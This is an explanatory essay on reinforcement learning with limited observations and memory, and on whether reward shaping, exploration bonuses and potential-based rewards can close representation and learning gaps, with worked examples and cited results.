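# Can changing an agent's reward make up for what it cannot see or remember?

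## Agents that cannot tell different situations apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each time step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Researchers model such tasks as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

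An agent's objective is long-run reward, usually measured by the return. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its value function gives the expected return from following the policy starting in each state. Every finite MDP has a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state and is optimal from every state.

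### What the sensors leave out

That guarantee assumes that the agent sees the state. Most agents see only an observation, which is what their sensors detect at one step and may leave out part of the state. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, used the term perceptual aliasing for the problem that arises when two or more states require different actions but give the agent the same observation. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, describes a robot that can see only forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, which it cannot tell from what it sees.

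States that look alike do no harm when the same action suits both. Baisero's lecture slides, *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*, contrast two mazes in which the agent sees only the three-by-three patch of cells around it. In one, a fixed reaction to each patch still leads to the goal, though not always by the shortest route. In the other, any fixed set of reactions fails from one side of the maze. Even perfect knowledge of the optimal policy would not help there, because, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out, an agent cannot follow that policy if it cannot determine which state it is in.

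The standard model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is an MDP with two additions: a set of observations, and for each state the probability of each observation. The true state still obeys fixed transition probabilities, but the agent has to act on what it observes. One option is a memoryless policy, which chooses actions from the current observation alone. At the other extreme the agent can use everything it has seen and done, and it can compress that history without loss into a belief state, the probability it assigns to each hidden state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

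b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front reweights each state by how well it fits the new observation. Treating the belief as the state turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP, so the plain guarantee holds again. However, the agent needs a model of the environment to compute the update, and beliefs form a continuous space even when there are only two or three hidden states.

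Large modern models still have this difficulty. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify handwritten digits by searching through small glimpses, with limits on looking back. Ten multimodal models did very well when they saw the whole image at once but clearly worse when they had to piece it together, partly because they often stopped exploring too early.

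### Changing the reward instead

The obvious remedies for an agent that cannot tell different situations apart are better sensors and more memory. An easier one is to change only its reward. Reward shaping adds rewards to those of the task, typically for progress towards a distant goal. Intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience rather than from the task, as with an exploration bonus for reaching a state not yet visited in the episode. Reward redesign replaces the task's reward function. All three separate the objective reward, by which the designer judges the agent, from the internal reward, which the agent maximises. The textbook picture treats the two as the same.

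There is a good practical case for changing an agent's reward. In *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996), Kaelbling, Littman and Moore advised giving agents local reward signals wherever possible, since rewarding a robot for each step in the right direction, and not just for arriving, can speed learning significantly. But that advice concerns an agent that could do the task and is slow to learn it. It may not apply to an agent that cannot see what it needs to see, and a very small example shows why.

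### Two states that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, built a task with two actions, A and B, and two states, 1a and 1b, that give the same observation. Taking B in 1a or A in 1b gives a reward of +R and moves the agent to the other state. Taking A in 1a or B in 1b gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

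From any state, action A takes the agent to 1a and action B takes it to 1b. So from the second step on, the agent earns +R whenever its action differs from its previous one and −R whenever it repeats the same action. An agent that sees the state can easily alternate between the two actions, but one that neither sees the state nor remembers its last action cannot do so reliably.

Here are the expected returns with R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

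| Policy | Best start | Worst start | Even chance of either start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full information: the right action in each state | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deterministic and memoryless: always the same action | −8 | −10 | −9 |
| Even coin-flip at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating A and B | 10 | 8 | 9 |

With full information, the agent earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10. A deterministic memoryless policy has only one observation, so it must always choose the same action. If that action suits the starting state, the agent earns 1 once and −1 at every later step, for a return of 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −8. If it does not, the agent earns −1 at every step, for a return of −10. The coin-flip policy is equally likely to earn 1 or −1 at each step, so its expected return is 0. Alternating between the actions earns −1 at the first step in the worst case and 1 at every later step,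 for a return of −1 + 9 = 8.

Zero is not just the coin-flip's score but the limit for any memoryless policy, at least when both starts are equally likely. Suppose the agent picks A with probability p. Two successive actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the mean reward from the second step on is

2p(1 − p) − [p² + (1 − p)²] = −(1 − 2p)²

This is never positive, and it reaches 0 only at p = 1/2. With an even start, the first step also averages 0, so no choice of p gives a positive return. If every episode began in 1a, choosing B slightly more often (with probability 19/36) would raise the return from 0 to 1/36. If every episode began in 1b, the policy should favour A instead. So no single memoryless policy is best from both states. Singh and colleagues prove that this can happen under aliasing in general. They recommend judging policies by average reward per step, which does not depend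 on the starting state in tasks where every state keeps recurring.

### What aliasing costs, and what wins it back

One general result that Singh and colleagues drew from the task is that confusing just two states can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount. The gap between full information and the best deterministic memoryless policy is 2γR/(1 − γ), or 18 with the numbers above, and it grows without limit as R increases. Raising R arguably only changes the units, but raising γ widens the gap without changing them. At γ = 0.99, an agent with full information earns 100, one that repeats a single action earns at most −98, and the coin-flip policy still earns nothing.

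The coin-flip's advantage over any fixed action can also be arbitrarily large, whereas in MDPs randomising never improves on the best deterministic policy. Kaelbling and colleagues give an everyday example. A robot leaves an office for a printer and may end up in either of two halls that look the same but need opposite turns. If it always reacts the same way, it can get stuck in one of them forever, which makes the average journey infinitely long. The best random policy, which heads east with probability about 0.6 and west with probability about 0.4, always reaches the printer eventually.

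Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (1998), measured the effect on larger tasks. In one, an eleven-cell grid, the agent senses only the walls to its east and west and whether it has reached the goal or a penalty cell. The best deterministic memoryless policy earned a reward of 0.024 per step, and the randomised policy their algorithm learned earned 0.047. An earlier method with memory had reached 0.12. In a job-scheduling task, randomising raised the share of jobs placed from 87% to 95%.

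How far this generalises is disputed. van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, think the benefit of randomising depends on how the observations divide the states. They cite benchmark results by Cohen and Parmentier that cast doubt on whether randomising helps in general. In the same benchmark, computed memoryless policies came within 20% of the optimal POMDP value in 60% of the problems. The two-state task was designed as a worst case, and many partially observable tasks are much easier.

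Alternation does better than the coin-flip because it uses memory. The agent needs only one bit, to record its last action. When both starting states are equally likely, that bit raises its return from 0 to 9. More memory would not help. The agent has nothing to remember at the first step, so any policy averages 0 there, and the remaining steps can add at most 9. The agent starts with a fifty-fifty belief about its state and is certain of it after one action. It still loses at most 2R, however long the task goes on.

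A clock would serve as well as a record of the last action, since "A on odd steps, B on even steps" produces the same behaviour. Policies that change with time are called non-stationary, and Singh and colleagues excluded them from their search because keeping time is a form of memory. A clock matters even more in an example from Sinha and Mahajan (2024), *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. An agent walks along an endless row of cells, and its observations do not identify which cell it is in. Each cell has one right action, which gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward. The wrong action gives −1 and sends it back to the beginning. A list of actions fixed in advance gets the maximum return of 10 at γ = 0.9, while the best stationary deterministic policy gets about 4, and randomising added almost nothing in simulation. Sinha and Mahajan also prove that randomising brings no further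 gain once the policy may change with time. An agent that acts on its belief state gains nothing from either a clock or randomising.

The memory can be simple. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave the agent a few bits that it can set and clear, and included those bits in its observations. In one of their tasks, a cart moves back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot see whether it is loaded. One bit of memory is enough to solve this task. An agent with finite memory can therefore be treated as a memoryless agent with a richer set of observations. An agent's policy class is the set of policies it can carry out, given its observations, memory and function approximator (the neural network or table that holds the policy). Adding a bit of memory enlarges this class.

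### Two gaps

An agent can fall short of full-information performance because its policy class contains nothing better, or because its learning method has not found the best policy in the class. Write J(π) for the expected objective return of policy π, J* for the best return with full information, and Π for the agent's policy class. The total shortfall of the policy π̂ that the agent ends up with then splits in two:

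J* − J(π̂) = [J* − max J(π) over π in Π] + [max J(π) over π in Π − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the representation gap and the second is the learning gap. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state of the two-state task, the representation gap is 19 for an agent that must always choose the same action, 10 for one that can choose at random, and 1 for one with a bit of memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) collects larger tasks in which memory measurably improves performance.

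Williams and Singh give an example of the learning gap on the same task, measured in average reward per step. They started their algorithm from a poor policy that chose A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. By the formula above, this policy earns −(1 − 0.2)² = −0.64. Over 50,000 iterations, the two probabilities moved to about one half each and the average reward approached 0, so the learning gap shrank from 0.64 to nearly 0. The representation gap was 1 throughout, since full information earns 1 and the best memoryless policy earns 0.

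The boundary between the learning gap and the representation gap depends on which policies count as available to the agent. For example, a learning method might output only deterministic policies even though the machine it runs on could flip coins. With an even start, it finishes at −9 when 0 was possible. That loss of 9 is part of the learning gap if the class of available policies includes random ones, and part of the representation gap if it does not. The two gaps have different remedies, so it helps to state the class before arguing about the gap.

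### Why the learning gap does not close by itself

Under aliasing, more training is far from certain to close the learning gap. Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Trying every policy is impractical, because four actions and thirty observations already allow 4³⁰ policies, about a billion billion.

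Allowing randomness does not make the search easier. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, studied "blind" controllers, which receive no information and choose actions with the same probabilities at every step. The agent in the two-state task is one of these. Finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, although one can find the best single action by testing each in turn. The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, finding the size of the largest set of points in a network with no two joined. Each point becomes both a state and an action, with penalties arranged so that the lowest achievable penalty determines the size of that set. A fast method for blind controllers would therefore solve the network problem quickly too.

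Finding the best policy for a POMDP is generally harder when the policy can use memory. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) recounts that the problem is then PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, which researchers believe makes it harder than the memoryless version, and undecidable over an infinite horizon.

The trouble arises because choices interact. In an MDP, the agent can improve its action in each state separately, and the improvements add up. Under aliasing, changing the action at one observation also changes how often each hidden state lies behind the other observations, so the actions chosen there may no longer be right. van Zuijlen and Antunes address this by improving one time step at a time and recomputing the affected quantities after each change. Their method never makes the policy worse, but it guarantees only a local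 optimum, a policy that no change at a single step can improve. Popular learning methods that update each estimate from the next one have another weakness under aliasing, because they settle on values that blend the hidden states.

A new internal reward changes what the learning method searches for, but it gives the agent no new sensors or memory, and the designer still judges the agent by the original objective reward. The question is which of the two gaps a change of reward can close. For the memoryless agent in the two-state task, this means asking whether another reward could lift its objective return above 0 per step, or could at most help it get from −0.64 to 0.

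## Which changes to a reward keep the best policy

An agent that sees the true state and can store an action for each state has no representation gap, so changing its reward can affect only the learning gap. The change may help the agent find the best policy sooner or lead it to a worse one. The theory of reward shaping, developed for such agents, identifies the changes that never alter which policies are best. People who disagree about agents with limited senses all accept this theory.

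### When only progress pays

Extra rewards can go wrong even when they are chosen sensibly rather than at random. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

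*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a version small enough to work out by hand. Four positions in a row lead to a goal. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. Going straight to the goal from the first position gives a return of −3 + 100 = 97. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move between positions. A forward move then gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects an unlimited return, while going straight to the goal gives 106.

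The same sum works for any loop. If a loop has L moves that each carry a penalty c, and k of them earn a progress bonus p, one lap yields kp − Lc, and the agent gains by looping whenever that is positive. Discounting makes looping less attractive but does not always prevent it. In Klassen's example, a lap is worth 2 − γ, and endless laps are worth (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 that is about 51, against 103 for the direct trip, so the agent still heads for the goal. At γ = 0.999 the loop is worth about 501 and the direct trip 106, so the agent loops. A flawed bonus can therefore cause no problems in tests at one discount factor and still cause looping at a higher one.

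### The shaping theorem

The cure is to charge as much for a retreat as the agent earned for the advance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. In the bicycle example, Klassen sets the potentials of the four positions to 0, 3, 6 and 9. Forward moves still earn an extra 3, but backward moves now lose an extra 3. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 in total, as it did under the original reward.

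The proof takes one line of algebra. Along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels similarly, and so on. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains, so the new return is G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

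Starting the sum at an arbitrary state gives the form that learning algorithms use. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. With shaping it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This holds for every policy, so one that is 5 points short of the optimum is still 5 points short after shaping. The cancellation also doesn't depend on what the agent saw along the way, and the later argument about limited agents relies on this.

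The 2025 lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result to Porteus, who proved something similar in 1975 under the name "transformation method". They trace the word "shaping" to B. F. Skinner's work on training animals in the 1930s.

Any potential keeps the best policy the same, but some are far more useful than others. The ideal choice is V*(s), the best return obtainable from s. The shaped reward for an action is then its real reward plus γV*(s′) − V*(s), which averages 0 for an optimal action and less than 0 for any other. The agent can therefore pick the best action by comparing average immediate rewards, without looking ahead. A designer who knew V* would not need the agent to learn, so in practice the potential is a rough guess at V*. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. They estimated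 the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential.

### In what sense the rule is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make the agent choose wrongly in some task. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) gives a version of the construction behind this result. If a bonus is not potential-based, some detour collects a different total bonus than the direct route to the same place, say Δ more. In a task where the direct route earns Δ/2 more real reward, the direct route is better, but adding the bonus puts the detour ahead by Δ/2.

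Whoever builds this counterexample can choose the transitions and rewards after seeing the bonus, so the condition is necessary for a guarantee made before knowing how the environment works. In a particular task, many other changes are harmless, such as doubling every reward or adding a bonus too small to reverse any ranking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives the full set of harmless changes for each task. However, partial knowledge of the environment may not allow many more changes. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even when the reward designer has certain kinds of information about the transitions.

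### Shaping as a first guess

If shaping leaves the best policy alone, how does it help? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, has a surprisingly deflating answer for one large family of methods. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step it corrects the entry for the action just taken, in proportion to the error

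r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Take two such learners and give them the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Their errors are:

First learner: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Second learner: r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

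Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can be taken outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both learners therefore make the same correction at every step, and their entries for each state s always differ by exactly Φ(s). Most ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between a state's entries. Examples are always taking the action with the highest entry, doing so with occasional random moves, and the common "softmax" rule, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled entry. The two learners behave identically under any of these rules.

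So for these methods, shaping amounts to a first guess at the values, which experience then corrects. A good guess speeds up learning, while a bad one can make it extremely slow, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially.

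Even a perfect potential can slow learning if the agent's initial action values are poorly chosen. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a 25-by-25 grid with V* as the potential, which gives optimal actions a shaped value of 0 and all others a negative value. If the initial values are also 0, every untried action looks as good as the best one, so the agent wastes time trying them. Starting slightly below 0 avoids this, because the value of the first optimal action the agent tries rises above the others and stays there.

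The practical importance of the equivalence is debatable. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes its conditions as unrealistically strict and cites work proving that shaping speeds up learners that build a model of the environment. The proof also doesn't cover potentials that change over time. A deep neural network has no table of values to initialize, so it may be much easier to give it a guess through the reward than through its initial weights. Wiewiora mentions another exception, which is that a potential can be any function of the true state, including parts that the agent's representation leaves out. Shaping might therefore help an agent with a restricted representation, but Wiewiora left that case for future research.

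### What happens when an episode ends

The cancellation in the proof runs on forever, but most training consists of episodes that stop. If an episode stops after N steps in state s_N, one more term survives:

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

The agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so this term can change the best policy. It did no harm in Klassen's row of positions because every completed trip ended at the same goal and there was no discounting.

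*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to an exit with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the other leads to an exit with reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with reward 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

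The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when a time limit cuts it short. The two exits are then worth 0 and 100 again. The shaping reward on the final move cancels whatever potential the agent had built up, so the agent gains nothing extra by ending in a state with high potential. If the same state appears in the middle of another episode, it can keep its ordinary potential. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but that only moves the problem to the states just before the exits.

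### Bonuses for novelty

Unlike potentials, exploration bonuses don't require any idea of where the goal is, which explains much of their appeal in tasks where real rewards are rare. The simplest kind adds a reward of α/n on the nth visit to a state. In other kinds, the agent trains a network to predict what it will see next and receives a bonus when the prediction is wrong. In random network distillation (RND), one network learns to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the size of the imitation error, which is large in unfamiliar places.

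These bonuses generally fail to meet the condition, mainly because the agent gains a bonus for arriving somewhere new and loses nothing on leaving. The total bonus then depends on the route, and a longer route often collects more. The bonuses also depend on the history of training as well as on the current move, so the same transition may bring a large bonus at one time and none later. That alone would not break the condition, since Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials can vary with time.

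The α/n bonus can make an agent stall. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) derives when waiting gives a higher return than moving on. If an agent is about to receive a reward of 1 at the goal, waiting one step lowers the discounted value of that reward by 1 − γ. If the agent has already visited its current cell n times, waiting also adds a bonus of α/(n + 1). With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the first wait loses 0.005 and gains 0.0125, and the agent benefits from waiting for three steps. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the first wait loses 0.01 and gains 0.0025, so stalling never increases the return.

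Unlike a bonus based on visit counts, a bonus for surprise may never shrink. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 by putting a "noisy TV" into a simulated maze. The screen shows random images that no amount of training can predict, so the prediction error stays high and the agent stays to watch. Even a small steady bonus is enough to keep it there. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 at every step has a discounted total of 2, twice as much as a reward of 1 for exiting. Rewarding accurate predictions instead can lead the agent to settle in front of a blank wall.

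The effect also occurs without a television. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where real rewards are extremely rare, agents with the RND bonus tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". Someone who trained an agent on Pokémon had a version of the problem with the game's animated bushes.

### Making the agent pay the bonus back

Designers often deal with this by shrinking the bonus until the odd behaviour stops, but this also shrinks its benefit and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to keep the bonus and provide that guarantee. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the method deducts all of them, adjusted for discounting. If γ = 0.9 and the agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first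 two steps of a three-step episode, the final deduction is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35. Discounted back to the start, the deduction is worth 1.9, the same as the two bonuses.

The guarantee holds because, partway through an episode, any bonuses the agent has yet to receive will cancel out by the end. The only other effect on its future reward is the deduction for bonuses already received, which the agent can no longer change. This argument applies only if episodes end and each bonus depends only on what the agent has done so far. Most novelty bonuses meet the second condition. "Empowerment", which rewards an agent for having many options open, does not, because the reward depends partly on future actions.

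Because bonuses are nearly always positive, the deduction at the end of an episode is large. The agent may therefore learn at first that late parts of an episode are bad, when those are often the parts it most needs to explore. Forbes and colleagues subtract the running average from each bonus, which makes the expected deduction zero. In a small cliff-walking task, agents with the raw RND bonus or the unadjusted deduction never reached the goal. With the average subtracted, the agent did as well as it did with no bonus.

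The later paper by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues lets the designer choose when to repay each bonus. The designer must subtract each bonus exactly once in total, and never before the agent has earned it. Every schedule that meets these conditions keeps the best policies, and together these schedules cover every policy-preserving reward of the potential-based form. They tested this on DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent saw only part of the grid but had a recurrent network for memory. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal after training, with the training steps needed in brackets. Both repayment rows use the version with the average subtracted.

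| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 35.9 (2.95 million) | Did not learn the task |
| Raw bonus | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 62.0 (6.07 million) |
| Bonus repaid at the end | 36.4 (1.67 million) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |
| Bonus repaid after 10 steps | 36.8 (1.85 million) | 38.0 (1.19 million) |

In the first setting, where the agent gains nothing by stalling, the choice of method made little difference to the final policy. In the second, the agent took far longer routes than necessary with the raw bonus. Repayment at the end helped, but the agent still took 51 steps when 38 were clearly possible. The theorem proves that repayment preserves the best policy, but training did not reach that policy, so a large learning gap can remain even with a reward that has this guarantee.

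In longer tasks that gap becomes the main problem. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, and none of them beat the raw RND bonus. When the bonuses were deducted at the end of the episode, the agent never scored, because the deductions have to be adjusted for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 from a thousand steps earlier requires a deduction of about 23,000, which overwhelms everything else the agent is learning. Deducting each bonus one step later worked better but still fell short of the raw bonus. A different approach, fading the bonus to zero over the first half of training, did well early on, but performance collapsed as the bonus ran out.

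Their own method drops the requirement that bonuses cancel. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future return, keeps separate estimates for real reward and for bonuses. If an action is worse than the current policy on real reward, the method lowers the bonus, if necessary, just enough to keep the action worse overall. If the action is at least as good on real reward, the method raises the bonus, if necessary, so that the action does not look worse. All the versions they tried scored higher than raw RND, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the version that phased in the corrections during training.

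This guarantee needs stronger assumptions than the earlier ones. The proof uses the true values of actions, but the agent has only the critic's estimates, which are poor early in training. The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm will not settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. In return, the method works without episodes and allows bonuses that depend on future actions.

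### Shaping over what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues treat bonuses for novelty and rewards for progress as the same kind of thing. Their agent does not know which environment it is in and has only a prior probability for each possibility. They combine the agent's whole history with its physical state to form the state of a larger decision process, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A policy in this process is a complete learning algorithm, since it specifies what to do after any experience.

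The value of a situation in this larger process has two parts: the value of being in that physical state, given what the agent believed at the start, and the value of what the agent has learned since. A reward for getting closer to a known goal reflects the first part, and a bonus for visiting new places reflects the second. In the noisy TV case, the agent mistakenly receives a bonus as if it were learning something, when nothing on the screen could help it earn more reward.

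A potential φ can depend on the entire history h, and the extra reward at each step is then γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h′ is the history one step later. The same cancellation shows that this leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged, and Lidayan and colleagues prove that no other form of bonus guarantees this. They tested this kind of bonus by training agents to play a game with two levers, one of which paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%. Each agent had ten pulls and did not know which lever was which. When the potential was the number of pulls on whichever lever paid out first, agents trained faster and could still learn the best strategy. Agents given that number directly as a bonus learned to stick with the first lever that paid out, even when it was the worse one.

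That theorem's guarantee covers the learning algorithm over its whole lifetime, but most designers want the policy that the agent ends up with to be good. Lidayan and colleagues have a second theorem for this, which requires that the potential never fall during training and that it have an upper limit. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards leave a final term γᴺφ that policies can influence. Because the potential never falls and is bounded above, it must eventually have almost no room left to rise. From then on, no policy can gain more than a tiny amount by raising the potential further, so whichever policy scores best with shaping is very nearly the best without it. The episodes must all have the same length, so if one ends early, the designer has to give the remaining shaping rewards on the last step.

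The number of different places visited so far meets both conditions when the number of places is finite. With a hundred levers, only one of which gave a reward, a potential equal to the number of levers tried made the agent explore more, and the agent still settled on the right lever. When the agent received a bonus for varied behaviour instead, it kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.

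Surprise bonuses need more work because prediction errors go up and down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting them into two parts. The first is an ordinary potential Φ, equal to a fixed model's prediction error in each state. An agent that stays in front of a noisy TV then earns (γ − 1)Φ per step, which is a small loss when the error is positive. The second part rewards the best accuracy that the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which watching random images cannot increase forever.

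Lidayan and colleagues object to the repayment methods, which deduct every bonus at the end of an episode. They argue that this makes no sense when the bonus stands for knowledge, since the agent still has the knowledge when the next episode begins. Their alternative retains that value, but its guarantee for the final policy is approximate and holds only late in training, while the repayment guarantee is exact and applies from the first episode.

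Their last experiment shows that a safe change to the reward may not help the agent learn. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out, and each step gives a reward of -1. Rewarding the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley led to policies that avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Turning that distance into an ordinary potential removed this incentive but did not help the agent learn, possibly because the car lost the reward it had gained each time it rolled back down. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner and did not learn to avoid it.

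## The view that no reward can lift the limit set by observations

An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to treat them alike, whatever its reward. On the most pessimistic view of reward design, a new reward may change which policy the agent learns, but not how good its best available policy is. This view rests on two short proofs. One shows that potential-based shaping never reorders a limited agent's policies, and the other puts an upper bound on what any reward can achieve.

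### Shaping moves every policy by the same amount

The shaping theorem concerns policies that choose actions from the true state. Its proof, however, uses only the sequence of states that the agent passes through, and the shaping rewards cancel along that sequence however the agent chose its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, use this fact to extend the guarantee to agents with a limited view. In their tasks an agent crosses a nine-by-nine grid to reach a goal, seeing only a small patch of cells and remembering nothing. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, every policy π satisfies

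J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

where J′ is the expected return with shaping and E[Φ(s₀)] is the average potential of the starting state. The same number therefore comes off the return of a policy that uses the true state, one that uses a single observation and one that flips a coin. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves a converse. If a new reward changes the return of every trajectory by the same constant, it differs from the old one only by potential-based shaping.

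Time limits require a small correction. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stop each episode after 324 steps and, contrary to Grześ's advice, keep the ordinary potential at the final step. This leaves a term of γ³²⁴Φ in the return, and at γ = 0.99 the factor γ³²⁴ is about 0.04. The term can change one policy's return by at most about 0.04 times the potential's largest magnitude, and the difference between two policies' returns by at most twice that. In all but one variant of their experiments, the potential is never positive, so the leftover terms have the same sign and the bound on the difference is halved. The leftover terms could therefore change the ranking only of policies with nearly equal returns.

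The two-state task from the first section can be used to check this. Suppose the agent starts in 1a, γ is 0.9, and the designer assigns a potential of 5 to 1a and 0 to 1b. Staying in 1a then adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 to the reward, moving from 1a to 1b adds −5, moving back adds 4.5, and staying in 1b adds nothing. The total reward for action A is now −1.5 in 1a and 5.5 in 1b, while for B it is −4 in 1a and −1 in 1b.

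| Policy, starting in 1a | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternating, B first | 10 | 5 |
| Alternating, A first | 8 | 3 |
| B with probability 19/36 at every step | 0.03 | −4.97 |
| Even coin-flip | 0 | −5 |
| Always B | −8 | −13 |
| Always A | −10 | −15 |

Always choosing B, for instance, earns −4 once and −1 on every later step, for a return of −4 − 9 = −13. Every policy's return falls by 5, so the best memoryless policy still chooses B with probability 19/36. The returns would not change if the agent started in 1b, and they would all fall by 2.5 if it were equally likely to start in either state.

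The invariance holds for discounted return, but it can fail for average reward per step, the measure that Singh and colleagues recommend under aliasing. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split each shaping reward into the change in potential and a remainder of (γ − 1)Φ(s′). The changes average to zero over a long run, but the remainder does not. In the two-state task, an agent that chooses A with probability p is in 1a for a share p of the time, so the remainder averages −0.5p. This moves the best value of p from 1/2 to 7/16 and lowers the agent's objective reward by 1/64 per step. A designer who judges by the average should therefore use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, which omits the discount and so has no remainder.

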